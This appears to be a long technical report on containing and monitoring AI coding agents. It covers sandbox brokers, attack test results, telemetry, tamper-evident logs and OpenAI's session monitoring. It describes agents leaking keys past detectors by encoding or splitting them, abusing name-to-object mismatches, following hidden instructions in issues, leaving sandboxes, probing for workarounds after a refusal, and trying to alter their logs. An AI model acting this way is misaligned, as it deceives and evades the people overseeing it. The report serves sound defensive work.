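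Suppose the agent tries to read config.txt, which is a link to the project's password file. The broker follows the link, finds that the password file needs approval, and shows the reviewer that file's real name. Before reading the file, the broker compares its identification number on the disk with the one recorded earlier, and refuses the request if they differ. The approval covers one request on one object and expires after ten minutes. For a commit, it also covers the exact content to be committed, so the agent can't add a file after the reviewer has approved.

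A script could evade all this by opening the password file itself. The broker therefore runs every script and program in a second sandbox, with rules that it generates from the same policy. These programs have no network access and can't start other programs.

Commey tested the design on a Mac with 74 scripted attacks, assuming the attacker already had complete control of the agent. Each test checked whether the harm had actually occurred, for example whether a secret had reached a server. The comparison included a command sandbox modelled on those in current products.

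| Set-up | Attacks that succeeded | Held for a person | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 74 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool allowlist | 66 | 0 | 8 |
| Allowlist and command sandbox | 56 | 0 | 18 |
| ZTAC broker without the cell | 12 | 13 | 49 |
| Full ZTAC | 2 | 14 | 58 |

Both successful attacks on the full ZTAC system sent a key to an approved host. One encoded the key and the other split it across two requests, so the broker's search for known key formats missed them. ZTAC therefore doesn't reliably stop keys from leaking through approved services.

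The suite also imitates 10 published incidents, six of which match findings by Cohen and colleagues. The command sandbox stopped four of the 10, while ZTAC blocked seven and held the other three for a person to review.

The 56 figure probably makes current products look worse than they are. Commey's command sandbox protects no files inside the project, whereas Claude Code and Codex both protect some hooks and settings. Eleven of the 74 attacks also target signed requests and approvals, which the command sandbox lacks by design. Without those 11, it still failed to stop 45 of 63 attacks, while ZTAC failed to stop two. Commey designed both ZTAC and the attacks, and didn't run the affected products.

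ZTAC also depends heavily on human reviewers. When Commey removed the approval step, 18 more attacks succeeded, a larger increase than from removing any other single defence. The 14 attacks held for review fail only if the reviewer rejects them, and the paper leaves out cases where a misleading description persuades the reviewer to approve.

The strict rules block some ordinary work. With a simulated reviewer who approved everything, ZTAC completed 43 of 46 single operations, with eight approval prompts, but only four of seven longer workflows. For example, it couldn't create a virtual environment. In the failing-test job, the package manager couldn't reach the registry and Git couldn't push the fix, so both transfers would have to go through the broker's own web tool. The delay is small, at 4 milliseconds for an empty request and about 9 to 18 milliseconds for each program that Commey measured.

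While building the test suite and reviewing the code, Commey found eight flaws in ZTAC, seven of them mismatches between a name and the object it referred to. In one, a reviewer approved reading a test certificate, and the agent then pointed the same file name at the passwords and used the approval to read them. Commey fixed all eight. But the code that ZTAC relies on is only about 3,200 lines long, and its author was looking for this kind of mistake, so larger products probably contain more such mismatches.

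Docker's release notes for November 2026 support that guess. Docker changed its sandbox to refuse a saved folder whose path now leads to a different folder. It also stopped its delete command from removing the wrong sandbox when another one takes over the name after the user confirms the deletion.

### Scoring a sandbox layer by layer

Buyers have few ways to compare sandboxes on any of this, since products with very different limits all use the same word. georgebuilds' *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* proposes a score for each of seven layers. A strength of 0 means no enforcement, and 1 means that the program inside can ignore the limit. At 2, separate software enforces it, and at 3 the operating system's kernel does. At 4, the thing to protect doesn't exist inside the sandbox at all. A second score, from 0 to 3, measures how finely someone can adjust the control. The author gives Claude Code,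 running on the developer's machine, these strengths:

| Layer | Question | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Compute isolation | What separates the agent from the host? | 3 |
| Resource limits | Can it exhaust the processor, memory or disk? | Not addressed |
| Files | What can it read, write or delete? | 3 |
| Network | What can it contact? | 3 |
| Credentials | Can it see or steal secrets? | 1 |
| Actions | Can it carry out destructive operations? | 2 |
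| Logging | Can anyone see what it did? | 2 |

The scheme counts data theft as covered only if files, network and credentials all score at least 2, and Claude Code's credentials score is too low. But the developer can configure Claude Code to give commands a placeholder instead of a key. *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, a fuller copy of the scoring rules, gives placeholders a 3, which would let Claude Code pass.

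Another rule limits any control with an "escape hatch" to a score of 1. By default, Claude Code can retry a failed command outside the sandbox with approval. On a strict reading, this would reduce its file and network scores to 1 until an administrator turned off these retries, so the same product can pass or fail depending on its settings and how the scorer reads the rules.

A deeper limit is that the scheme scores the type of mechanism, so a bug such as the Docker flaw doesn't change the score. An external credential proxy gets the top strength of 4 because the secret never enters the sandbox. That remained true of Docker Sandboxes while the flaw existed, even though the proxy could send the secret to an unauthorized party. Under the scheme's rules, however, scores based on documentation are preliminary, and scores of 3 or more ideally need hands-on testing.

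The author also recommends combining products and taking the higher score at each layer. This assumes that the products work together, but they don't always. For instance, Codex's Linux sandbox may not start inside a container.

*The AI escape is a red herring*, a TechRadar article by the chief executive of Coder, which sells development environments, brought the scheme to a wider audience and largely endorses it. He reports that the scorers inferred nearly every entry from documentation. He also notes that the scheme has no layer for what happens after containment fails, such as an automatic shutdown, and that the logging score does not measure how quickly a warning reaches a person. When he tried to score OpenAI's test environment from public accounts of the Hugging Face attack, he found too little information to score most layers.

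### Were these failures just misconfigurations?

Coder's chief executive argues that sandbox escapes are a distraction, because many sandboxes are badly built and a properly configured one would have changed the course of the Hugging Face attack. Some of the cases above fit this view. Anthropic blamed the separation around its tests, and GitLab's customers can require the sandbox. In the Amazon case, a tightly limited role would have left the attacker with little to use.

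But customers could not have fixed Docker's credential check, its missing ICMP rule or its DNS gap by changing settings. Cursor and OpenAI had to change their products to close the holes that Cohen and colleagues found. Even in the Hugging Face case, the chief executive notes that the agents used a previously unknown flaw in the proxy. Better configuration might have limited what they could reach afterwards, but nobody could have used it to fix a flaw they didn't know about. Sandbox settings also don't address harmful code that an agent writes into the project it is supposed to change.

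Product flaws therefore outnumber misconfigurations among these cases, but the cases aren't a representative sample. Researchers earn credit and bounties for publishing flaws in well-known products, while a company that misconfigures its own sandbox has little reason to announce it. Misconfiguration may well be more common than these cases suggest.

*Secure Agent Harness Execution*, by the security vendor CrowdStrike, states that none of the agents the company uses for simulated attacks has escaped its sandbox, which has seven independent layers of control. The company is describing its own system, and the claim covers only the models and tests it has tried so far.

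Newer models may also be harder to confine. Anthropic has seen Claude models leave a sandbox to finish a task, and says that more capable models are better at getting around restrictions "nobody thought to write down". A company that switches to a more capable model could therefore find that its existing sandbox settings no longer confine the agent.

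## What do the logs of a coding agent record?

After a sandbox fails, the company has to work out what the agent did. There may be up to four records of the session, written by different programs and stored in different places.

### Four records of one session

The harness saves a transcript, which contains the text the model received, its tool calls and their results. Claude Code and Codex keep transcripts on the developer's machine. The harness can also send short event records, called telemetry, to a collector, a central server that gathers them from every developer in the company. The operating system, or a security tool that watches it, records which programs start, which files change and which network connections open. The services the agent contacts keep their own logs, and Git's history stores the code changes.

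The table below shows roughly what the four records would contain for the failing-test job. The telemetry column assumes that telemetry is turned on and Claude Code's other settings are left at their defaults.

| Step | Transcript | Telemetry | Operating system | Services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the issue | The issue's full text | A tool ran, and the size of its result | A connection to the code host | Perhaps a request for the issue |
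| Installs a package | The command and its printed output | A shell command succeeded | The package manager, its install scripts, the files they wrote and their connections | A download from the registry |
| Runs the tests | The test results | A shell command failed or succeeded | The test programs | A database login, if the tests use one |
| Edits files | The edit | An edit tool ran | A file changed | Nothing |
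| Opens a pull request | The command and its result | A shell command succeeded | A connection to the code host | The account, the branch and the whole change |

A package's install script can contact a server without printing anything. The transcript would show only a successful installation, while the operating system's record would include the connection. But that record doesn't show why the connection was made, and developers' laptops start programs and open connections all day. OpenAI (2026) combines agent logs with security alerts for its own staff. An alert from a laptop's security tool starts the investigation, and Codex's logs then supply the original request, the approvals and the tool results.

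Kovrr's *What OpenTelemetry Can and Cannot Tell You About Your AI Agents* (2026) calls agent telemetry a record of intent and the logs of outside services a record of effect. Kovrr sells software that joins the two, so it has a commercial reason to stress the difference. The two records also overlap, since a push that the code host refuses will normally print an error, which the transcript keeps. But an agent's own record may miss the later effects of an action. Kovrr cites an attack from early 2026 in which a hidden instruction in a GitHub issue led GitHub's Copilot to leak a repository's access token. According to Kovrr, the step looked like any other completed tool call in Copilot's telemetry.

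Service logs have gaps too. Amazon's CloudTrail records every administrative request and whether Amazon allowed it, but it records reads of individual stored files only if the customer turns on that logging and pays for it.

### A sample event

If the agent committed the rounding fix, Claude Code would send an event that includes these fields. The field names come from Anthropic's documentation, and the values are invented.

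| Field | Example value | Sent by default? |
|---|---|---|
| event.name | tool_result | Yes |
| event.timestamp | 2026-11-12T10:42:07Z | Yes |
| user.email | dev@example.com | Yes, if the developer signs in with a Claude account |
| session.id | 5b1e… | Yes |
| prompt.id | 91c4… | Yes |
| tool_name | Bash | Yes |
| success | true | Yes |
| duration_ms | 240 | Yes |
| decision_source | user_temporary | Yes |
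| full_command | git commit -m "Fix invoice rounding" | No |
| git_commit_id | 7f3a… | No |
| git_branch | fix-rounding | No |

All events that follow a request share a prompt identifier, which links the commit to the developer's request. Without the last three fields, the company would know only that a shell command ran for about a quarter of a second and succeeded.

### Traces and spans

Claude Code, Codex and several similar tools export telemetry through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring data. The standard defines three kinds of signal. Metrics are numbers over time, such as tokens used per hour. Logs are individual events like the one above. Traces show how the parts of a job are related. A trace consists of spans, which are units of work with a start, an end and some descriptive fields. A span can contain other spans.

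In Claude Code, each request from the developer starts a new top-level span. Model requests and tool calls become spans inside it, and each tool call contains one span for the wait for permission and another for the execution. With invented timings, part of the failing-test job might look like this:

```
Request: fix the failing test         6 min
├─ Model request                      4 s
├─ Tool call: install package         95 s
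│  ├─ Waiting for permission          80 s
│  └─ Execution                       15 s
├─ Model request                      6 s
└─ Tool call: run tests               20 s
```

If the agent hands part of the job to a second agent, the second agent's spans appear inside the tool call that started it. Claude Code also passes the trace's identifier to the commands it runs, so a build script that supports OpenTelemetry can add its own spans to the same tree. Tracing is still in beta, and a company has to turn it on separately from the other signals.

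OpenAI's Codex can send log events for the start of a conversation, each prompt, each approval decision and each tool result, and can report which network connections its proxy allowed or refused. All of this is off by default. Cline, another coding agent, also sends events only after someone enables OpenTelemetry. According to GitHub's *Enterprise-managed OpenTelemetry export for VS Code and CLI* (2026), administrators can set the destination of Copilot's telemetry for a whole organisation and decide whether it includes prompts, responses and tool content.

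When the command-line version of Codex runs with network access off, which is the default, its telemetry events can't reach the collector. OpenAI advises customers to allow network access to the collector's address.

Engineers developed tracing to find slow services. Dapper, the Google system that Kovrr identifies as the origin of the technique, kept one trace in 1,024. That sample is enough to find a slow step, which will recur in other traces, but it could miss an unauthorised push that happens only once. A company that adds agents to an existing monitoring system should therefore check that the system keeps every event.

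### Elastic's deployment

Niemi, in *Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic*, describes how a security team set this up for its own engineers. Elastic sells the database and security software involved. The team monitors Claude Code and Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, in five steps:

1. The IT department installs a settings file on each machine that turns on Claude Code's telemetry and gives the collector's address. Users can't override it. Administrators configure Cowork separately, in Anthropic's admin console.
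2. The agents send their events to a gateway that Elastic runs, which checks an access token.
3. The gateway reads the product's name in each event and sends Claude Code and Cowork events to separate streams in the database.
4. The database treats every field as text by default, so the team converts costs, durations and token counts into numbers that analysts can add up.
5. A final step unpacks the details of each tool call, so that analysts can search for a particular command or connected service.

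Claude Code leaves prompts and tool arguments out of its logs by default, but Elastic turns on logging for both. In current versions, logging prompts also exports the model's replies unless the company using Claude Code blocks them, according to Anthropic. Elastic's published settings still don't collect file contents or command output, which Claude Code sends only in traces or in full copies of its exchanges with the model.

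The data can support alerts on unusual shell commands, unexpected connections to internal systems, users who approve risky tools automatically, and unusually expensive sessions. After an alert, analysts can pull up the rest of the session and match its commands to the laptop's process records by machine and time. That match could be ambiguous if a developer runs several agents at once. Niemi says the team is still building towards these uses and doesn't report how many incidents the team has caught this way. Claude Code only supplies the events, so customers must write any alerts themselves.

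Some of Niemi's account no longer matches the documentation. He says each event's sequence number always rises within a session. Anthropic says the count restarts with each new process, so a resumed session can repeat numbers, and analysts should sort by time first. Niemi also says Cowork includes prompts and tool details by default. Anthropic says current versions leave them out, although some older versions sent them.

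### A field test of five agents

Kovrr gave the same task to Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot CLI and Claude Cowork, and captured their telemetry over six sessions. Four of the five recorded both the shell command and its output. Codex CLI produced 2.7 megabytes of telemetry for the four-step task.

The products use different names for the same things. OpenTelemetry has standard field names for AI systems, but the share of span fields that used them ranged from 5% to 100% across products. A rule that looks for a standard name will find nothing in a product that uses another name, and no error will appear. The standard names may also change. In the version Kovrr examined, OpenTelemetry marked all 188 stability labels for AI fields as still in development.

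Kovrr's other claims hold up unevenly against the product documentation:

| Kovrr's claim | What the documentation says |
|---|---|
| Codex sends a command's full output. | OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* mentions only an "output snippet". |
| Gemini CLI goes furthest in recording approvals, because it separates human approval from automatic approval. | Claude Code and Codex also record whether a user or a setting made the decision. |
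| Cowork sent prompts from one version of its interface but not from another, and had no setting to control this. | Anthropic describes a setting that controls it, and says the default differs between current and some older versions. |
| Each agent reads its telemetry settings from a file or variable that the developer controls. | Claude Code and Copilot let administrators impose settings, as Kovrr acknowledges. Kovrr didn't test this. |

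The differences over Codex and Cowork may only reflect different versions, since the products change quickly. In Kovrr's most worrying result, Copilot CLI sent 407 kilobytes of data, including prompts, over an unencrypted connection without warning, when it was supposed to stop exporting. Six sessions on one task can't show how often such things happen, but they are reason enough for a company to inspect what its own agents send.

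### Whose action was it?

When a developer starts a Claude Code session, the agent has no account of its own. Anthropic says Claude Code's events attribute every command and edit to the developer. The events also contain a session identifier, so an investigator with the telemetry can tell that an agent ran the command. The code host's log may not show that an agent was involved if it pushed with the developer's token.

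Even the telemetry may not identify the person using the agent. If Claude Code uses an API key or reaches the model through a cloud provider such as Amazon, the session has no Claude account. The events then identify the installation and the session, and the company has to add the person's identity itself. Kovrr warns that Copilot's and Gemini's events can't be traced to anyone unless the company has mapped their identifiers to people in advance. OpenAI requires its own staff to sign in to Codex through the company's workspace, which also puts their activity in the company's compliance logs.

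A company can add several identifiers, and each restores something different:

| Identifier | What it restores | What can still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Separate account for the agent | Whether the agent or a person used a service | The person who started the agent |
| Session identifier | Which run of the agent acted | Any link to service logs that don't include it |
| Prompt identifier | Which of the developer's requests came before the action | Instructions the agent read elsewhere |
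| Label in the commit message | That an agent helped to write the change | Proof, since anyone who writes a commit can add or omit the label |

A separate account also fits least privilege best, because the company can give it fewer rights than the developer has. But it can hide which person made a request. In Claude Tag, which lets employees call on Claude in a Slack channel, Claude acts under an identity that the whole organisation shares, and Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the user fields to find out who asked. With any shared account, according to Kovrr, combining the logs produces a list of possible people instead of a name. An account for each pairing of agent and developer would avoid this, but the company would have many more accounts to manage.

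A commit label stays with the code, so a reviewer can see it years later without access to the telemetry. With detailed logging on, Claude Code also records the identifier of each commit the agent makes in the telemetry, so an investigator who starts from a suspicious line can look up the session. But many teams combine a branch's commits into one when they merge it, and Git then creates a new identifier that the telemetry doesn't contain. Claude Code also doesn't report the commit's identifier if the developer commits the agent's edits by hand.

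The instruction the agent followed is the hardest part to recover. Suppose the customer's issue contains hidden text, and the agent follows it and uploads a file. Every event would have the prompt identifier of the developer's request to fix a test. The preceding prompt, which Niemi suggests explains why the agent ran a command, would therefore point to the developer, who never asked for the upload. Elastic's settings would capture the request and the upload command but not the issue's text, because the agent received that text as a tool result. The investigator would need the transcript, a trace with tool content switched on, or the original issue, which the customer may since have edited.

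The model's reasoning might help explain the upload. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* recommends a field for the rationale behind each decision, but Claude Code removes the model's extended thinking from the exchanges it exports, whatever the settings.

### Approval as an event of its own

Claude Code sends one event when a tool call is approved or refused, and another when the tool finishes. The decision event matters most for refusals, because a refused call never produces a result. It records whether the decision came from a setting, a script or the user. If it came from the user, the event also distinguishes a single approval from "don't ask again", and a refusal from a dismissed prompt. Another event records changes of permission mode, such as a switch to one that skips prompts.

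The records become vaguer after the first approval. If the developer tells Claude Code not to ask again about a test command, the log lists a setting as the source of the decision for later runs. It lists the same source for company policy and harmless built-in tools, so the event doesn't show which rule applied. An investigator would have to find the earlier approval to learn that a person had allowed the command. In Cowork's automatic mode, where a classifier model can approve calls, the log also lists a setting as the source, and only a separate field shows the classifier's verdict.

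Kovrr checked all 67 of OpenTelemetry's standard fields for AI models and their tool connections and found none for permission, consent or a human decision. A company that kept only standard fields would therefore discard its approval records.

### Secrets and personal data

A more detailed log helps an investigator more, but it also does more harm if it leaks. In the failing-test job, a test might print the database password when it fails. The password would then be in the transcript and in any central store that collects command output. With tool details turned on, Claude Code exports each shell command in full, including any key it contains.

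OpenAI advises customers to leave prompt text out of logs unless their policy explicitly permits it, to treat tool arguments and output as sensitive, and to remove sensitive values at the collector where possible. AWS recommends removing personal data before a log reaches storage, because afterwards everyone who can read the log can read the data. But automatic removal can miss secrets in unfamiliar formats and may delete details that an investigator later needs.

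Leaving out all content doesn't make the records anonymous. Regardless of the content setting, Cowork's basic data includes the paths of the folders a user connects, which can reveal the name of a client or an unannounced project. For customers who use Anthropic's own service, it also includes the user's email address.

### How long the records last

Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default, and administrators can change the period. The deletion runs only when someone starts Claude Code, so an unused laptop keeps its transcripts for longer. AWS recommends keeping debugging logs for 7 to 14 days, logs that support operations and incident investigations for 30 to 90 days, and compliance records for one to seven years. According to Kovrr, the EU's AI Act sets a minimum of six months for organisations that use high-risk AI systems, though Kovrr doesn't claim that ordinary coding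 agents fall into that category.

Investigators can compare two records only for the period that both cover. If the agent added a harmful line to the billing library and nobody noticed for three months, Git's history would still contain the line and the name on the commit. The default settings would have deleted the transcript two months earlier, along with perhaps the only copy of the text that misled the agent. Keeping transcripts longer would help, but it would also leave secrets and personal data exposed for longer. One compromise is to keep basic event data for years and full transcripts for a few months, with longer storage for sessions that touched sensitive systems.

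### Recording an agent and recording a person

An agent's transcript can contain every page the agent read and every command it ran, with the output. Few employers have a comparable record of a human developer's work, though they may have the developer's commits and logins and the laptop's process records.

The agent's logs also record what the developer does, including when they make each request, which edits they accept or reject, and, if the company collects prompts, the full text of their requests. One of Claude Code's standard metrics measures how long a user spends typing and reading responses. NIST's control on recording users' sessions calls for consulting legal counsel, yet a company could collect much of the same information about its staff by logging their agents.

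Responsibility for a harmful change is harder to assign when an agent makes it than when a person working alone does. If a developer pushes the change by hand, the name on the commit usually belongs to the person who decided to make it. If an agent pushes it, the developer may have asked only for a test fix, an administrator may have written the rule that allowed the push, and a stranger may have written the text the agent followed. Complete logs could identify all three, but the company would still have to decide who is responsible.

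## Can the logs be trusted, and who reads them?

An investigator who relies on an agent's logs has to assume that the agent didn't change them. The safety of that assumption depends on where the company keeps the logs. When the sandbox is off, the agent's commands can change any file the developer can, including the transcripts on the developer's machine. When it is on, transcripts outside the folders the agent can write to are safer. Telemetry that has already reached a central collector is safer still, unless the agent can find a key to the collector.

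OpenAI's models sometimes tried to erase or alter their message logs during the tests behind the Hugging Face attack. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, none of the attempts the company observed affected the logs its monitors read.

### How a hash chain exposes changes

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code, its hash. The same text always produces the same hash, and nobody has a practical way to find a different text that produces it. In a hash chain, the program that writes the log computes a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the hash before it:

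h_i = H(h_(i−1) || e_i)

Here, e_i is entry number i, H is the hash function, and the two bars mean joining two pieces of text end to end. The first entry uses a fixed starting value, h_0. Suppose the agent in the failing-test job follows hidden text in the customer's issue, and its log has five entries:

| i | Entry e_i | Hash h_i |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the issue | H(h_0 \|\| e_1) |
| 2 | Installed a package | H(h_1 \|\| e_2) |
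| 3 | Uploaded a file to an unknown host | H(h_2 \|\| e_3) |
| 4 | Ran the tests | H(h_3 \|\| e_4) |
| 5 | Opened a pull request | H(h_4 \|\| e_5) |

Suppose someone tries to hide the upload by changing entry 3 to "Downloaded a file". A checker who recomputes the chain gets a new h_3, which doesn't match the stored one. But the hash function is public, so the culprit can also recompute and replace h_3, along with h_4 and h_5, which depend on it. The company therefore needs a copy of h_5 somewhere the culprit can't reach, and that copy is enough to check all five entries.

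The hash chain does not detect two problems. If entry 3 was already false when the program wrote it, the hashes match the false entry and the check passes. If someone deletes entries 4 and 5, the first three still form a valid chain, and a checker can notice the deletion only with an outside copy of h_5 or another outside record of the log's length.

Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, designed a stronger log for a machine that an attacker might take over. An earlier version, Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, gives the construction, which adds a changing secret key to the chain:

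1. Before the log starts, the machine and a trusted computer elsewhere agree on a first key.
2. For each entry, the machine uses the current key to compute an authentication code for the latest hash in the chain.
3. The machine then hashes the key to get the next one and destroys the old one.

An attacker who takes over after entry 5 finds only the key for entry 6. Nobody can run a hash function backwards, so the attacker can't recover the earlier keys or forge the first five entries. They can still delete entries, but the trusted computer will detect the loss when the two machines next communicate.

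The scheme also encrypts each entry with a key that depends partly on the type of entry. The chain covers the encrypted text, so an auditor can check the whole log but read only the types of entry that the trusted computer allows. If an agent's transcript were logged this way, an auditor could confirm that it was complete without seeing any passwords in it.

Schneier and Kelsey write that once attackers control a machine, they can make it log whatever they want, and no security measure can protect those later entries. Cryptography can't prevent deletion either. Preventing it requires storage that nobody can overwrite, and their examples are a writable CD-ROM and a paper printout. Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. AWS recommends a modern equivalent, a storage mode called Object Lock, for logs that a company needs as compliance evidence. AWS also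 lists keeping audit trails in alterable storage without integrity controls as a common mistake.

Schneier and Kelsey say the problem doesn't come up if the machine always has a fast, reliable connection to the trusted computer, because it can send each entry as it writes it. Most coding agents are close to that position, since they have to contact their model at every step. A company that streams its telemetry to a collector therefore needs hash chains mainly to show outsiders that its own staff didn't edit the log, and less to defend against the agent. However, the fullest record is the transcript, which stays on the laptop, where it is easiest to change.

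### Signing records at the sandbox's exits

A company has to make sure that a program the agent can't influence writes the log, because storing the log elsewhere doesn't correct entries that were false when written. Ghosh built Tracekit Box around this idea. The agent runs in a microVM with no network card, and a program on the host controls every exit from the microVM.

When the agent tries to download a package, for example, the request goes to a proxy on the host. The proxy passes it to a signer, a separate program that holds the signing key and can't be reached from inside the microVM. The signer checks the request against its policy, signs its decision and adds it to the run's hash chain. The proxy connects only after that, and the signer then adds a second record with the outcome. Commands that someone starts from the host go through the same procedure, and so does each file in the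 finished change before it reaches the developer's copy of the project.

The signer also signs records of some events it does not decide, such as each use of a secret key. Each of these records has a label showing whether the information comes from the host itself or relies on what the microVM sent, so a reviewer can see which entries depend on the agent's input. When the job ends, the operator exports the records as a single file that anyone can check offline.

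Tracekit Box fails closed, unlike the default Claude Code and GitLab sandboxes. It won't start without a signer, and if the signer stops responding, it refuses every later command and connection. If it can't store a record that a reviewer would need, it stops the job and notes the gap. The reason, according to Ghosh, is that a reader otherwise can't tell whether an event never happened or went unrecorded.

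The value of the signatures depends on who could reach the signing key:

| Set-up | Who could sign a false record |
|---|---|
| Signer under the developer's own user account | Any program running under that account, but not the agent |
| Signer under a separate account | An administrator, or whoever controls that account |
| Separate machine that countersigns the log at intervals | The same people, but they couldn't rewrite countersigned records unnoticed |
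| Automated job on GitHub | The job itself |

All the records in Ghosh's paper come from the weakest kind of signer, so they show that nobody changed them afterwards but not whose machine produced them.

Ghosh tested the system with 13 automated checks on a real host, and all passed in 28.5 seconds. In one, the signer refused a command that would have shut it down. In another, the proxy blocked a secret that a program tried to send in the wrong part of a request. The last check exported the records and verified them. Each check covers one typical case of a guarantee. Ghosh also ran 15 fuzz tests, which feed a program large amounts of malformed input, and they found nine flaws, all since fixed. The most serious could have sent a real key to an unapproved site while the signed record showed only the approved one, and this false record would have passed every integrity check.

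These are the developer's own tests, and nobody has yet instructed a capable agent to escape the sandbox. Ghosh didn't benchmark the system's speed. Because the log covers only the exits, a script that starts a hundred commands can appear as a single command. For most encrypted connections, the log contains the destination but not what the agent sent. Ghosh therefore claims only that a verified file is intact, "not that the job was correct or benign".

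Somebody still has to judge that. In Ghosh's demonstration, the signer's standard rules flagged all 39 network connections as suspicious, although most had an ordinary purpose such as installing software. Flagging doesn't block a connection, but a reviewer couldn't have used the flags to pick out the one that mattered.

### OpenAI's review of its own coding agents

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on reviewing agents' sessions at scale. A language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads the full record of each session in the company's standard internal deployments, including the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. It assigns a category and a severity, and people see only the sessions that look like a problem. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports the results as of March 2026:

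| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Period | Five months |
| Sessions reviewed | Tens of millions |
| Time of review | Within 30 minutes of the session's end |
| Highest-severity alerts | None from real sessions |
| Moderate-severity alerts | About 1,000, many from OpenAI's own deliberate tests |
| Traffic outside the review | Less than 0.1%, mostly unusual or local set-ups |
| Share of problems the review misses | Unknown |

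OpenAI reserves the highest alert level for rare, serious behaviour, such as an agent coherently scheming against the company. The moderate alerts went to its safety and security teams. In one case, the system refused an agent access, and the agent tried several workarounds before settling on a permitted approach. The review led OpenAI to discover that its own instructions had encouraged this. It rewrote them, which made similar incidents less common but didn't end them.

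The monitor also flagged every session that employees had reported, and others that nobody had reported. That is encouraging but a fairly low standard, because employees report only what they notice, and a problem that a busy developer can spot is probably easy for a monitor too. The comparison can't show how many harmful sessions both missed, and OpenAI says it can't yet measure that number with confidence on real work, where nobody knows in advance which sessions are harmful. In a separate test where an agent tried to sabotage code changes, the latest monitor performed perfectly, but OpenAI says the test is easier than real use in several respects.

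The small share of sessions outside the review is still a large number. If OpenAI had run 20 million sessions, 0.1% would be 20,000. Local and custom set-ups might also be riskier than average, since they may lack other standard safeguards.

A review after the session can't prevent what the agent does during it. If an agent sends out a file in the second minute of a session, the alert may arrive half an hour after the session ends. Tarre reports that a faster review could eventually allow checks before an action takes place.

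### What OpenAI has added since

OpenAI paused a long-running internal model after it took unwanted actions that earlier tests had not predicted. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that steps can look acceptable one at a time and still lead to an outcome nobody would approve. By July 2026, the company had a new monitor that follows the agent's whole session as it happens. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who can let the agent continue if the alarm was false.

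OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier incidents with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. OpenAI doesn't give the numbers, and a model doesn't always repeat its original actions in a replay. The first version of the safeguards was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since tuned them to interrupt people less often.

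OpenAI's agents carried out the Hugging Face attack during a cybersecurity evaluation, an area the review covered less well because OpenAI had concentrated on internal coding work. In August 2026, OpenAI said it would extend the monitoring to every workload in which a model has tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, and the most severe alerts now page someone at any hour. Teams are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false.

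OpenAI claims that this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be right, but by then the company knew what behaviour to look for. A page also helps only if someone acts on it. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team saw models reaching the internet in late May, and that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the evaluation continued. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes several signs that OpenAI missed or didn't act on. The rule about pausing after 30 minutes addresses the failure to act more directly than better detection would.

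In September, OpenAI extended the monitoring to customers. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says the monitoring covers all tool use in the public version of its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, at a "significant compute cost". The Next Web puts the extra computing for OpenAI's new safety monitoring at 20%. It doubts the monitoring's value, arguing that the big laboratories have discovered their agents' breakouts through manual audits and outside researchers, never through automated detection. OpenAI's timeline partly contradicts this, because an automated alert on 19 July began the investigation that linked its agents to the attack, though Hugging Face had disclosed the breach three days earlier.

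### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate reviewer, whether a model or a person, can produce mostly false alarms if harmful sessions are rare enough. Suppose a company runs 1,000,000 sessions, 10 of them harmful, and its reviewer catches 90% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. The reviewer would flag 9 harmful sessions and about 1,000 harmless ones.

The reviewer catches 9 of the 10 harmful sessions. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,990, or about 1,000. The company gets about 1,009 alerts, and only 9 of them, about one in 112, are real. So few are real because the base rate, the share of all sessions that are harmful, is one in 100,000.

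Different improvements change the result by very different amounts:

| Change to the example | Alerts | Real | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,009 | 9 | 0.9% |
| Reviewer catches all 10 harmful sessions | 1,010 | 10 | 1.0% |
| Reviewer wrongly flags 0.01% instead of 0.1% | 109 | 9 | 8.3% |
| 100 sessions are harmful instead of 10 | 1,090 | 90 | 8.3% |

Cutting false alarms to a tenth helps the people who read the alerts a great deal, whereas a perfect catch rate hardly helps them. But an automated reviewer usually cuts false alarms by flagging only the clearest cases, so it may miss more harmful sessions.

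If each alert takes an analyst 15 minutes, reviewing the original 1,009 takes about 250 hours, or more than six working weeks, to find nine of the ten harmful sessions. The tenth raises no alert, so analysts never see it. A company that runs a million sessions a month would need one or two people to review alerts full-time. They would spend most of their time dismissing false alarms, which makes it easy to dismiss a real alert by mistake.

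A second model can reduce the number of alerts that analysts have to read. Suppose it checks the 1,009 flagged sessions, keeps 90% of the harmful ones and clears 95% of the harmless ones. The analysts would then get about 58 alerts, 8 of them for harmful sessions. This works only if the second model makes different mistakes from the first. Two models from the same family may well flag the same harmless session or miss the same harmful one.

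OpenAI's monitor raised about 1,000 moderate alerts in five months, or roughly seven a day, which looks manageable by comparison. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, 20 million sessions would have produced 20,000 false alerts, so the monitor must flag harmless sessions at that severity far less often than the reviewer in the example. The low count doesn't show how many harmful sessions the monitor missed.

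False alarms do more harm when the reviewer can block an action in advance, because a false block stops a developer's work, while a false alert after a session wastes an analyst's time. The reviewer also makes many more judgments. If each session has 50 actions and the reviewer wrongly blocks 0.1% of them, about one harmless session in 20 will have at least one false block. Across a million sessions, that makes about 50,000 interruptions. A reviewer that acts in advance also has less evidence, because it can't see what the agent would have done next.

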